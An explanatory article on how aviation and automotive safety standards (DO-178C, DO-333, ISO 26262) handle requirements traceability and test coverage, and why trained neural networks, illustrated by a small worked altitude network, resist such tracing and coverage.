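# Input-output traceability of neural networks in safety certification

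## What do safety standards mean by traceability and coverage?

Input-output traceability means that for every input a neural network in a safety-critical system may receive, some requirement must account for its output. The issue arises in certification, the process by which an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft software. Standards for aircraft and cars already require requirements traceability, which is narrower. Developers must record links in both directions, so that every requirement has an implementation and every part of the implementation has a requirement. Committees wrote these rules for hand-written programs. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers that a training algorithm sets, which makes the links hard to record.

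The central document in aviation is DO-178C, issued in late 2011 to succeed DO-178B (1992) and published in Europe as ED-12C. It is formally voluntary. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes one acceptable way to comply with the regulations, but a developer who chooses it must follow it in every applicable respect. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy and Ledinot (2013) knew of no death since 1992 attributed to software that implemented its requirements wrongly, and they put the cost of verification at up to seven times that of the other development work. Their safety claim covers only faulty implementation, and developers can follow the whole procedure and still build the wrong thing if the requirement itself is wrong.

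The amount of work the standard requires depends on the assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The level depends on how a system is used, not on its technology. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe a hypothetical camera system that reads airport signs during taxiing. If it only reads the signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, level D is enough. A version that can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign needs level C, and one that steers an aircraft with no pilot needs level B or A.

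### One requirement, from the aircraft to the machine code

Take an invented example. A *system requirement* states that the aircraft shall warn the crew if it is about to land without its landing gear locked down. Software engineers turn this into a *high-level requirement*, which states what the software must do: switch the gear warning on when the gear is not locked down and either the aircraft is below 2,500 feet or the flaps are in the landing position, and keep it off otherwise. The design step then produces a software architecture (the components and their interfaces) and *low-level requirements*, which name the signals, the units and the variable that holds the result. DO-178C has a practical criterion for when the detail is sufficient, which Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, quote: a programmer must be able to write the source code directly,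 "without further information". Here the source code is a single line:

`gear_warning := gear_not_locked and (below_2500 or landing_flaps);`

A compiler translates the line of source code into executable object code, which engineers load onto the aircraft's computer. They write tests from the high-level and low-level requirements and run them on the executable code.

Each refinement also changes what someone must measure to check the requirement. In the airport sign system, the aircraft-level requirement is to recognise a sign less than 75 metres away. For the component that receives the camera image, Dmitriev and colleagues restate this distance as a sign height of 10 to 30 pixels. The aircraft-level limit of 500 milliseconds for detection becomes a limit of 100 milliseconds per image for the component.

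A trace is a recorded link between two of these items. It can be as simple as a comment with only the requirement's identifier, placed above a function, as in an example from Aravantinos and Diehl. For larger projects, *SWE-052*, a page of NASA's software handbook, recommends a matrix that people can read in either direction.

If a requirement can't be traced forward to any code, somebody probably forgot to write that code. Tracing backward from code to requirements catches additions. Suppose a programmer, tired of the alarm during simulator sessions, adds a line that silences it after thirty seconds. No requirement mentions silencing, so the line can't be traced to one. NASA calls such an item an "orphan". The team has to decide whether the line is necessary and, if it is, add the missing requirement. Otherwise the line is a dangerous example of an unintended function, which is behaviour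 that no requirement calls for.

Some legitimate requirements have no parent requirement because they come from design decisions. For instance, splitting a function between two components creates requirements for the messages between them, though no aircraft-level requirement mentions messages. DO-178C calls these derived requirements. Developers must write them down and pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

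Aravantinos and Diehl describe the trace as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument. The trace makes people think about why a piece of code exists and gives an assessor somewhere to look, but a wrong link and a right one look the same on paper. The evidence that the code does what the requirement states has to come from elsewhere, mostly from tests.

### Coverage as a check on the tests

Coverage measures how thorough the testing was. Engineers start with the requirements and confirm that each one has tests for both normal and abnormal inputs. But requirements rarely describe everything in the code, as Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Two programmers can implement the same requirement differently. For example, one might switch on a red indicator when the red light is on, and the other when the green and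 yellow lights are both off. Someone who writes tests from the requirement may not know which version is in the aircraft. Code with no requirement behind it may never run during the tests.

So the engineers run the tests they already have and record which parts of the program those tests exercised. This is structural coverage analysis. According to NASA's *SWE-189*, another page of the same handbook, unexercised code has four possible explanations:

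- the code does something essential, but nobody wrote the requirement;
- the requirement exists, but nobody wrote the test;
- the code is extraneous or dead, and the software does not need it;
- the code is deactivated, meaning that it runs only in some other configuration.

This step would reveal the code that silences the alarm after thirty seconds, even if someone had falsely traced it to a requirement, as long as no test left the alarm on that long.

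Under DO-178B and its successor, a tester may not cover an unexercised line simply by finding an input that reaches it and adding that input to the test set. Any added test must come from a requirement, if necessary a new one, and someone must compare the result with what the requirement prescribes. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce the official explanation that a tester who starts from the code cannot discover that a requirement has no code, and will tend to accept whatever the program outputs as correct. The committee behind DO-178B knew that requirements-based tests alone could not rule out unintended functions, and chose structural coverage as a technically feasible supplement. It claimed only that the combination would increase confidence.

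DO-178C uses three measures of increasing strength. *Statement coverage* means that every statement in the program has run at least once. For the gear warning, one test is enough. *Decision coverage* means that every decision, such as the expression on the right of that line, has come out both true and false. This takes two tests, both below 2,500 feet with the flaps up, one with the gear locked and one with it not locked. But a faulty program that checked only whether the gear was locked would pass both tests.

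*Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, fixes that weakness. A condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and", "or" or "not" in it, and a decision is an expression that combines conditions. MC/DC includes decision coverage and also requires the tests to make every condition both true and false, and to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own. The direct way to show this is to find two tests that differ only in that condition and give different outcomes.

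Write the gear warning as A and (B or C). Four tests are enough, with T for true and F for false:

| Test | A: gear not locked | B: below 2,500 feet | C: landing flaps | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | on |
| FTF | false | true | false | off |
| TFF | true | false | false | off |
| TFT | true | false | true | on |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the warning goes from on to off, so this pair isolates A. TTF and TFF isolate B, and TFF and TFT isolate C. For a decision with *n* independent inputs, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With three inputs that is four tests instead of eight, but the saving can be much larger in real avionics code. Hayhurst and colleagues report roughly 20,000 logical expressions in five level A units on two aircraft models. About four fifths had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing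 all combinations of 36 inputs would take 68.7 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, compared with a minimum of 37 tests for MC/DC.

Running fewer tests can let errors through, as the same example shows. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes (A and B) or C. All four tests give the same results as before, and by the definition above they also achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. The two versions differ only when the gear is locked and the flaps are in the landing position. This happens on every normal landing, and the faulty version would then sound the alarm. A tester who thought carefully about the requirement would surely include a normal landing, but the coverage figure would not show that one was missing.

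MC/DC can also miss errors in numeric thresholds. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC for the condition "altitude is greater than 2500", even though the programmer could have put the threshold almost anywhere between those values. Tests at 2499, 2500 and 2501 would find the mistake. Good testing practice calls for them, but MC/DC alone does not require them.

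The assurance level decides which measures apply. Hayhurst and colleagues list the allocation for DO-178B, and DO-178C kept it:

| Evidence | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cover every high-level requirement | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tests cover every low-level requirement | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Statement coverage | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Decision coverage | yes | yes | no | no | no |
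| MC/DC | yes | no | no | no | no |

Traceability requirements drop considerably from level C to level D. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) note in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that level D software does not need low-level requirements, so there are none to trace. At level A, developers must also separately verify any object code the compiler produces that does not trace directly to the source code. Source and object code can differ considerably. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which reach every source statement in logic-heavy code may reach 75 percent or less of the object code.

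### Proof instead of tests, and the rules for cars

DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, lets developers replace some tests, which each check one input, with mathematical proofs that can cover all inputs. The method has to be *sound*, meaning that it never declares a property true when it might be false. Before the supplement existed, Airbus had used this approach on parts of the A380, A350 and A400M software, with special permission from the authorities. In the procedure Moy and Ledinot describe, an engineer writes each low-level requirement as a logical contract that states what holds before a function runs and what must hold after. Once the function is written in C, a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract for every permitted input. For the gear warning, such a proof would fail at the misplaced brackets because it covers all eight input combinations.

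Structural coverage doesn't apply to a proof, because a proof runs no tests. DO-333 replaces it with four other activities. Developers must show that the proof covers each requirement completely and justify every assumption it rests on, such as the range of a sensor. They must show that the set of requirements is complete, meaning that it specifies an output for every input condition and the required input conditions for every output. They must rule out unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs. Finally, they must look for extraneous code by review or non-formal analysis.

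Among the rules for ordinary software, the completeness activity comes closest to input-output traceability. In the gear example, the requirement is complete only because it includes the words "and keep it off otherwise". Without them, it would fix the output for only three of the eight combinations, and a program could do anything in the other five without violating it. Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods cannot find every missing requirement, and Airbus relied on manual review for part of the completeness activity. In 2010, while the supplement was still in draft, Brown, Delseny and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and the main way to verify executable code (*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*).

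Cars have a comparable standard, ISO 26262, whose Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run the other way, from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Its tables are worded less strictly, grading each method at a given level as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) lists statement coverage as highly recommended for ASIL A and B and recommended for C and D. Branch coverage, which is close to decision coverage, is recommended for A and highly recommended from B upwards, according to the software company Qt. MC/DC is highly recommended at ASIL D. The reasoning is the same as in aviation. According to *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019), an uncovered part can mean either missing tests or unintended functionality.

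### What a neural network is

A neural network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. In many networks the result then goes through a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron with ReLU might take two altitudes, in thousands of feet, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. For altitudes of 7 and 4 it outputs 3. For 4 and 7 the sum is −3, so ReLU makes the output 0. A second neuron with the weights reversed outputs 0 and 3 for the same two pairs. Adding the two neurons' outputs gives the difference between the altitudes, whichever is higher. Practical networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers.

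A training algorithm sets the network's weights. In the most common form of training, engineers collect examples of inputs and label each with the correct output, such as a photograph and the position of the sign in it. They also choose the layers and a loss function, a formula for how wrong an answer is. The algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on the examples. The engineers test the trained network on other labelled data, change the design or settings, and train again until it performs well enough. Some systems keep learning in operation, but Dmitriev and colleagues exclude those and propose to certify a network with frozen weights. The function installed in the aircraft is therefore fixed, and consists of a short program that multiplies and adds and a long list of numbers that determine what it computes.

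## Why does a trained network not fit, and what would full accounting mean?

For a trained network, the chain from requirement to tested code breaks in three places. Engineers usually cannot write the low-level requirements, the source code contains almost none of the behaviour, and coverage measures that count branches require either one test or more tests than anyone could run. These problems are easier to follow in a network small enough to check by hand.

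### The altitude network

Take the two altitude neurons described above and give them a requirement: for two altitudes x1 and x2 from 0 to 10 thousand feet, the software shall return the difference |x1 − x2| to within 0.2, or 200 feet. The two neurons alone would do this exactly. But suppose training has left a third one, so that the network computes

`y = ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2 - x1) - ReLU(x1 + x2 - 10)`

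The hidden neurons are labeled h1, h2 and h3, in that order. The original pair, h1 and h2, implements the requirement. The output of h3 is zero as long as the two altitudes add up to 10 or less. When the sum is greater than 10, the network subtracts the excess from the answer. No requirement involves the sum of the altitudes, so h3 implements an unintended function.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output | Correct answer |
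|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |

The size of the error always equals the output of h3. The error exceeds the tolerance whenever the altitudes add up to more than 10.2, which happens in 48 percent of the square of possible pairs. If a programmer had written the third term by hand, a reviewer would have found code that traces to no requirement. In the network, the term consists of four numbers (two weights of 1, a bias of −10 and an output weight of −1) stored in a list with all the other parameters.

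### No low-level requirements

Engineers can write high-level requirements for a network as they would for any software. But Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers generally can't refine those requirements into an architecture and low-level requirements, because if they could split the task into steps that precise, they could program the steps themselves. People turn to networks when this has failed. Aravantinos and Diehl's main example is computer vision, where trained networks outperformed decades of hand-engineered methods. The difficulty therefore comes from the task, and any other learning technique that solved it would meet the same problem. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), some essential perception tasks in autonomous systems can be solved only with machine learning.

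*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this by comparing radar with cameras, both of which can detect other aircraft in flight. A radar emits energy and measures how long the echo takes to return, which gives the range, and well-understood algorithms such as the Fourier transform process the signal. Engineers can model every step from physics, so every step could have its own low-level requirement. With a camera, lighting and weather change the image drastically, and the image contains no range information to separate an aircraft from the background. Gariel and colleagues, who work at the aviation company Xwing, conclude that engineers have to analyse a camera system from the top down, by training a network for the whole task and then measuring statistically how well it performs.

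The gap matters from level C upwards, where tests have to cover every low-level requirement. It also affects the tests of the high-level requirements, which Aravantinos and Diehl replace with a labelled test set. They point out that nobody can expect a network to pass all of it. When conventional software fails a requirements-based test, someone has to fix it, but some failures are normal for a network, so someone must decide what share is acceptable.

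Dmitriev and colleagues close the gap formally by treating the trained network as a "design model". In DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, this term means a model from which programmers can develop source code directly. The requirements from which engineers built the model then count as the high-level requirements, and the chain from model to code stays intact. But such a model only lists the weights, without the reasons for them. For example, a design model of the altitude network would include h3, so the code for h3 would trace to the model even though the model doesn't explain why h3 is there.

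The argument of Aravantinos and Diehl also doesn't apply to every network. The altitude task is easy to decompose into "first altitude higher" and "second altitude higher". Some real networks imitate a function that engineers already have in another form, such as the networks Gariel and colleagues mention that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance algorithm for aircraft. Someone had decided what those networks should output before training began.

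### Code without the behaviour

Engineers call the use of a trained network on new inputs inference. For the hidden layer of the altitude network, the inference code could look like this:

```
for each hidden neuron i
    sum := bias[i]
    for each input j
        sum := sum + weight[i, j] * x[j]
    if sum > 0 then h[i] := sum else h[i] := 0
```

A similar loop computes the output. The same lines of code would run a layer of a network for an unrelated task if they were given a different list of numbers.

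Developers can certify this program by the ordinary rules. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) proposes developing the inference software under DO-178C and then verifying the installed network as a black box, using measures such as its false positive rate. The second step is necessary partly because converting the network for the aircraft's computer can alter it slightly, for instance when engineers round the weights to save memory. The ACETONE framework generates certifiable C code for networks on single-core processors, and Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) extended it to several cores in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*.

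A test of this code reveals little. Given the pair (4, 2), the altitude network correctly outputs 2. The test executes every line and takes the "if" both ways, because h1 is positive while h2 and h3 are not. Every decision in the code has only one condition, so this single input achieves statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC.

Larger networks behave the same way. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, trained on five datasets that included photographs, driving scenes and malware. For every network, the ten inputs executed 100 percent of the lines of Python code used for training and testing, and for most networks one input was enough. Yet the ten inputs never drove more than 34 percent of a network's neurons above the chosen threshold, and they drove 1.5 percent or less in the three networks for ImageNet, a large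 collection of photographs. *TensorFuzz* (2018) explains that the underlying software may contain many branches, but most of them depend on the size of the matrices, which the network's architecture fixes, so different inputs tend to run the same lines in the same way.

In ordinary software, structural coverage would expose an added line like the one that silenced the gear alarm. But the same line of code computes h1, h2 and h3, so a coverage tool reports that line as covered from the first test onwards.

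DO-178C has rules for data as well as code. Dmitriev and colleagues list an objective that a parameter data item file, which holds values loaded alongside the program, must be "correct and complete". This makes sense for most data, since an engineer can compare a table of runway lengths with a survey, but there is no document to compare a bias of −10 with. Gariel and colleagues consider the weights at least as important as the code that processes them, and they think the DO-178 process breaks down here because requirements no longer lead to explicit lines of code.

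### Too many branches, or none

A programmer could also write out each neuron separately, with its own "if" that turns it on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on for a given input. With n neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* that MC/DC is intractable for networks with ReLU, because the branching possibilities grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If the neurons instead use the inverse tangent, which is a smooth curve, they contain no branches, so a single test satisfies MC/DC.

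The claim about ReLU is too strong if MC/DC is read literally. MC/DC concerns the conditions inside one decision, and each ReLU is a decision with one condition. The tests only have to turn every neuron on and off at least once, so 2n tests are always enough for n neurons if each neuron can be turned both on and off. Two tests are enough for the altitude network. At (2, 4) only h2 is on, and at (5.1, 5.0) h1 and h3 are on while h2 is off. The network passes both tests, since it returns 0 for the second pair, only 0.1 away from the correct answer.

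The number of *combinations* of branches grows exponentially. MC/DC does not require testers to try every combination, but the combination affects the output because each activation pattern makes the network compute a different linear formula. When only h1 is on, the altitude network computes x1 − x2. When h1 and h3 are both on, the x1 terms cancel and the network computes 10 − 2·x2, which does not depend on the higher altitude.

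The altitude network has eight conceivable patterns. Two of them would need h1 and h2 on together, which is impossible, since each altitude would have to be higher than the other. The other six all occur:

| Neurons on | When this happens | What the network computes |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 is higher, sum at most 10 | x1 − x2 |
| h2 | x2 is higher, sum at most 10 | x2 − x1 |
| none | altitudes equal, sum at most 10 | 0 |
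| h1 and h3 | x1 is higher, sum above 10 | 10 − 2·x2 |
| h2 and h3 | x2 is higher, sum above 10 | 10 − 2·x1 |
| h3 | altitudes equal, sum above 10 | 10 − 2·x1 |

The count depends somewhat on convention. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) counts a neuron as on when its sum is exactly zero. Equal altitudes then turn h1 and h2 both on instead of both off, but the total is still six. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, ignore inputs that lie exactly on a boundary. By their definition, the altitude network has four regions, which are the triangles formed by the two diagonals of the square of possible inputs.

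Their paper also shows that 2ⁿ often overstates the problem. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs. With k inputs, m randomly placed boundaries divide the input space into C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k) regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m neurons. For three neurons and two inputs, this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The altitude network has fewer because the boundaries of h1 and h2 coincide. When neurons greatly outnumber inputs, the sum is roughly mᵏ/k!. Hanin and Rolnick proved a bound of similar form for the average number of regions in deeper networks with random weights. They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions along two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count stayed near half the square of the number of neurons throughout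 training.

A network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons would have about 20 billion regions, compared with a ceiling of 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Even 20 billion is far too many for testers who have to derive each expected result from a requirement. The count is this far below the ceiling only because the network has so few inputs, and even a small image has hundreds. When inputs outnumber neurons, the formula gives the full 2ᵐ for a single hidden layer of m neurons, and the bound for deeper networks is no lower.

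MC/DC is no more informative for a network with smooth activations. Replacing each ReLU in the altitude network with a smooth curve that stays within a hundredth of it everywhere would remove all the branches. One test would then satisfy MC/DC, but the answer for (8, 4) would still be wrong by about 2. The number of branches depends on how the designer chose to build the network and is a poor guide to how much could go wrong in it.

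### Five ways to account for every relationship

If a network's behaviour is not set by its code or branches, it is unclear where a trace from a requirement should end. Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán raised this problem in a short contribution to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), workshop proceedings by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues. In their example, a car maker traces a safety requirement to stop for crossing pedestrians to an image recognition network with perhaps hundreds of millions of weights. They asked whether the links have to "penetrate" the network and point to specific parts of it. They saw three places where a trace might end: a "safety cage" built around the opaque network, a model of the network that people can interpret, or the training examples. In *Explainability First!* (2019), Borg added the code that calls the network, the architecture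 and the weights. He suspected that certification might need several of these together, because safety evidence tends to aim to be exhaustive.

Part of the disagreement is about what full accounting means. Let D be the operational design domain, the stated range of inputs within which the network is meant to work. Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and S(x) the set of outputs that the requirements permit for that input. For the altitude network, D contains all pairs of altitudes from 0 to 10, and S(x) contains every number within 0.2 of |x1 − x2|. "Every relationship between input and output is accounted for" could then mean any of the following:

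1. *Correct outputs*: for every input x in D, f(x) lies in S(x).
2. *Covering properties*: a list of properties holds, each for a stated region of inputs, and the regions together cover D.
3. *Justified parts*: every internal part of the network serves a requirement.
4. *Justified development*: every item of training data and every design decision has a recorded justification.
5. *Tested cells*: engineers have divided D into cells and tested at least one input from each, with a correct result.

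Input-output traceability in the strict sense is correctness of outputs across D. Researchers have also proposed methods for the weaker or different readings. For example, Cheng and colleagues propose linking individual neurons to input features, which belongs under justified parts, while Aravantinos and Diehl propose traces to training data and to engineers' decisions. Small changes to the altitude network show that success on one reading mostly doesn't guarantee success on the others.

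A list of properties guarantees correct outputs only if, at every input, every output that satisfies all the applicable properties lies in S(x). The faulty altitude network satisfies two reasonable-looking properties whose regions together cover D. The output equals the difference between the altitudes when they add up to at most 10, and never exceeds the difference when they add up to more. The second property could be a safety requirement for a system that must never overstate the separation between two aircraft. Yet the network returns −10 for two aircraft at the same altitude. Conversely, if all outputs are correct, every property that follows from the specification holds.

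Properties for real systems are often loose on purpose. For example, *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses a property that a driving network shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane. The property derives from a Virginia law against following too closely, but it uses a shorter distance than the law would demand and forbids acceleration without requiring the car to brake. Any violation of the property is therefore also a violation of the law. A failed test is strong evidence of a fault, but a network could pass every such test and still follow too closely at 15 metres.

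A network can give wrong outputs even if every part of it serves a requirement. For example, if we delete h3 and change the output weight of h1 from 1 to 0.9, both remaining neurons serve the requirement, but the network returns 3.6 for (8, 4), which is 0.4 too low. If we instead change only the bias of h3 in the original network, from −10 to −20, h3 stays off throughout D because two altitudes of at most 10 never add up to more than 20. Every output is then correct, though h3 still serves no requirement. It resembles dead code, except that it would become active if a faulty altimeter delivered a reading of 30.

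**Development.** Suppose all the training pairs came from flights below 5,000 feet, and someone has recorded the source of every pair, checked every label and written down why each pair belongs in the set. The altitude network makes no errors on these examples, and neither does the same network without h3, so the data don't favor either one. A careful reviewer would notice that high altitudes are missing and ask for more flights. Even then, justifying the training data wouldn't show that the network's outputs meet the requirement. An anonymous reviewer of Aravantinos and Diehl's paper similarly objected that their traces to training data give no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. Correct outputs don't imply a justified development either, since somebody could type in the right weights and keep no records.

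Suppose the six activation patterns are the cells, and a tester picks one input from each: (4, 2), (2, 4), (3, 3), (5.1, 5.0), (5.0, 5.1) and (5.05, 5.05). All six outputs are within 0.2 of the correct answer, although the network is wrong on nearly half of D. Few testers would choose such unlucky inputs, and a random input from the upper half of D would almost certainly expose the fault, but the rule allows this choice. The guarantee is complete only when every cell contains a single input, and testing every cell then means testing all of D.

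### Why images are out of reach for enumeration

Testing all of D is easy for the altitude network if the altimeters report in steps of 10 feet. Each then has 1,001 possible readings, and a computer can check the million or so pairs in about a second. If the altitudes are 32-bit floating-point numbers, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and checking them at a billion a second would take 38 years. Enumeration does work for some small networks. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), a collection of test problems for software verification tools, contains 607 safety properties with known answers, some of them established by trying all possible floating-point inputs.

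Possible images, however, are too numerous to check one by one. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size for pictures of single handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Checking them all at a billion images a second would take more than 10¹⁸⁷¹ years. The driving network that Mozumder and colleagues describe receives colour images of 900 by 256 pixels. At 256 levels per colour, the number of possible images has more than 1.6 million digits.

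Most of these images are noise that no camera would produce, but even the realistic ones are too many to test. If only one small image in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ looked like a digit, there would still be about 10⁸⁸⁸ to test. Gariel and colleagues accept that the input space of such networks is too large to test completely, and rely on statistics from a sample that spans the operational domain.

### The missing specification

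A mathematical proof would avoid enumeration, but proving that the outputs are correct still requires knowing S(x) for every x in D, just as exhaustive testing does. One short formula gives S(x) for the altitude network, but nobody has written a complete equivalent for perception tasks.

*The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception in automated driving, defines a perception task as a function from inputs to the "ground truth", for example from camera images to sets of boxes around the objects in them. A network is an attempt to approximate this function. People can evaluate the function one image at a time, by looking at the picture and drawing the boxes, but they can't write it down in general.

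In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask how to specify pedestrian recognition. A vehicle has to recognise human categories, and they cite evidence that rules can specify these only partially, so people also need examples. But ISO 26262 assumes that engineers have specified a component's safety requirements completely and can verify each refinement against the level above. Salay and Czarnecki note that aerospace standards make the same assumption.

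Mozumder and colleagues show that the output side of a requirement can be easy to specify while the input side is hard. In their driving rule, the output condition is that the acceleration must not be greater than zero. The input condition contains the phrase "in the same lane", and translating it into pixels would mean describing every type and colour of vehicle, every position within the lane, every curve, every style and age of lane marking, and all kinds of light. Instead, they fine-tune a text-to-image model on training pictures that match the phrase, use it to generate new pictures, and check whether the driving network satisfies the rule on them. This found faults, but it depends on a second neural network to generate scenes that match the requirement, which it does often but not always. The method gives a better sample of the relevant inputs but does not define which images the requirement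 covers.

One reply is that the training data already are the specification. Cheng and colleagues call them an implicit specification, to be combined with explicit rules such as traffic laws. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) takes the same view of perception, but adds that such a specification is not mathematically precise and that nobody knows how to state it in a formal language. Salay and Czarnecki reject treating training data as a specification. A specification applies to all the inputs it describes, possibly infinitely many, while a training set covers only its own examples and may not represent the rest. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the data may contain few of them. Road conditions can also drift away from those in the data over time. Training does not count as verification either, because the algorithm fits the network to the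 same examples that would be used to check it.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 still apply when the specification is missing or nobody can interpret the implementation. They gave the highly recommended methods double weight and averaged over the four ASILs. Without a specification, only 50 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods apply, even if people can understand the implementation. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the implementation, 97 percent of the testing methods apply, but only 26 percent of the verification methods, which include inspections and walkthroughs. A perception network typically has neither a complete specification nor an implementation that people can read.

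## Can requirements be traced to training data and design decisions?

Even if training data cannot serve as a specification, the data and a few choices by the engineers largely determine what a network does. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose tracing requirements to both. They would replace the software architecture and the low-level requirements with the training data, the network's architecture, and what they call the learning configuration. The configuration covers everything else that influences training, including the loss function, the random seeds, and the software and hardware versions.

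The substitution fits DO-178C's criterion for low-level requirements, which is that a programmer can write the code from them without further information. Here a training program takes the programmer's place and can produce the weights from the three items. The configuration should be complete enough that only one set of weights can result. Some of the new links need only good record-keeping. For example, developers should note which version of the dataset produced the installed weights, because this is easy to lose track of.

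But a reviewer can also use low-level requirements to check the code, by reading the two side by side. Nobody can compare 50,000 photographs with a list of weights in this way. The random seed is an extreme case, since developers have to record it to reproduce the network, but no requirement explains why it is 41 and not 42. Aravantinos and Diehl compare this with conventional code generators. Developers can't trust a generator without some further argument either, but they can at least inspect the code it produces.

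### Splitting the domain into parts

It is hard to trace a requirement to training data in a useful way. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example requirement "The function shall recognize obstacles in urban context". Every picture in the training set comes from a city, so every picture traces to that requirement, and the trace doesn't explain why any particular picture is there.

They therefore insert a new document, the *domain coverage model*, between the requirement and the data. It splits the operational design domain (ODD) into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Developers trace each picture to a part and each part to the requirement. A part with no pictures points to missing data, and a picture that fits no part has no justification. The same applies to complex labels. For example, if the network has to report where a pedestrian is, the labelled positions should cover the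 whole range of possible positions. Writing the model can also expose misunderstandings about the requirement, such as whether a stretch of motorway inside the city limits counts as urban.

The difficult decision is how finely to split the domain. If too many pictures trace to one part, the part is too broad to justify any of them. If too few do, the part is too narrow, and developers will never fill every part that small. Aravantinos and Diehl care only whether the final documents agree with each other, so they let developers adjust the domain model after seeing the data, which is unusual for a requirement. They don't define "too many" or "too few", which leaves a loophole. A developer with no pictures of snow could merge "rain" and "snow" into "precipitation" and regain full coverage without taking any new pictures.

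Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relies on the operational design domain (ODD) in its draft rules for machine learning but gives developers no further help in defining one. They devised a procedure and a table format for defining an ODD, and tried them on pyCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others defined for the same use.

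For the altitude network, a simple domain coverage model could classify each of the two altitudes as low (below 5,000 feet) or high. This divides the input domain into four parts: both low, both high, and two mixed. A training set collected entirely below 5,000 feet fills only one part, so even this simple model would reveal that the other three are empty.

### Counting combinations

Real domains have many more than two attributes. Suppose developers describe each picture by 10 attributes, such as weather, time of day and type of road, and each attribute has 4 possible values. A model with one part for every full combination would have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 parts, most of which would stay empty.

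Combinatorial coverage avoids this by counting combinations of only a few attributes at a time. *Pairwise* coverage requires every pair of values from two different attributes to occur together in at least one picture, such as fog with a roundabout or fog with night. With 10 attributes of four values each, there are 45 pairs of attributes and 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values for each, for a total of 720. In general, *n* attributes with *v* values each have C(n, t) · vᵗ combinations of *t* values. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the coverage of a dataset as the fraction of valid *t*-value combinations that occur in it.

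| Attributes considered together | Combinations to cover | Combinations in one picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 720 | 45 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 |
| all 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 |

Each picture contains 45 pairs, so covering all 720 takes at least 16 pictures, but a well-chosen set doesn't need many more.

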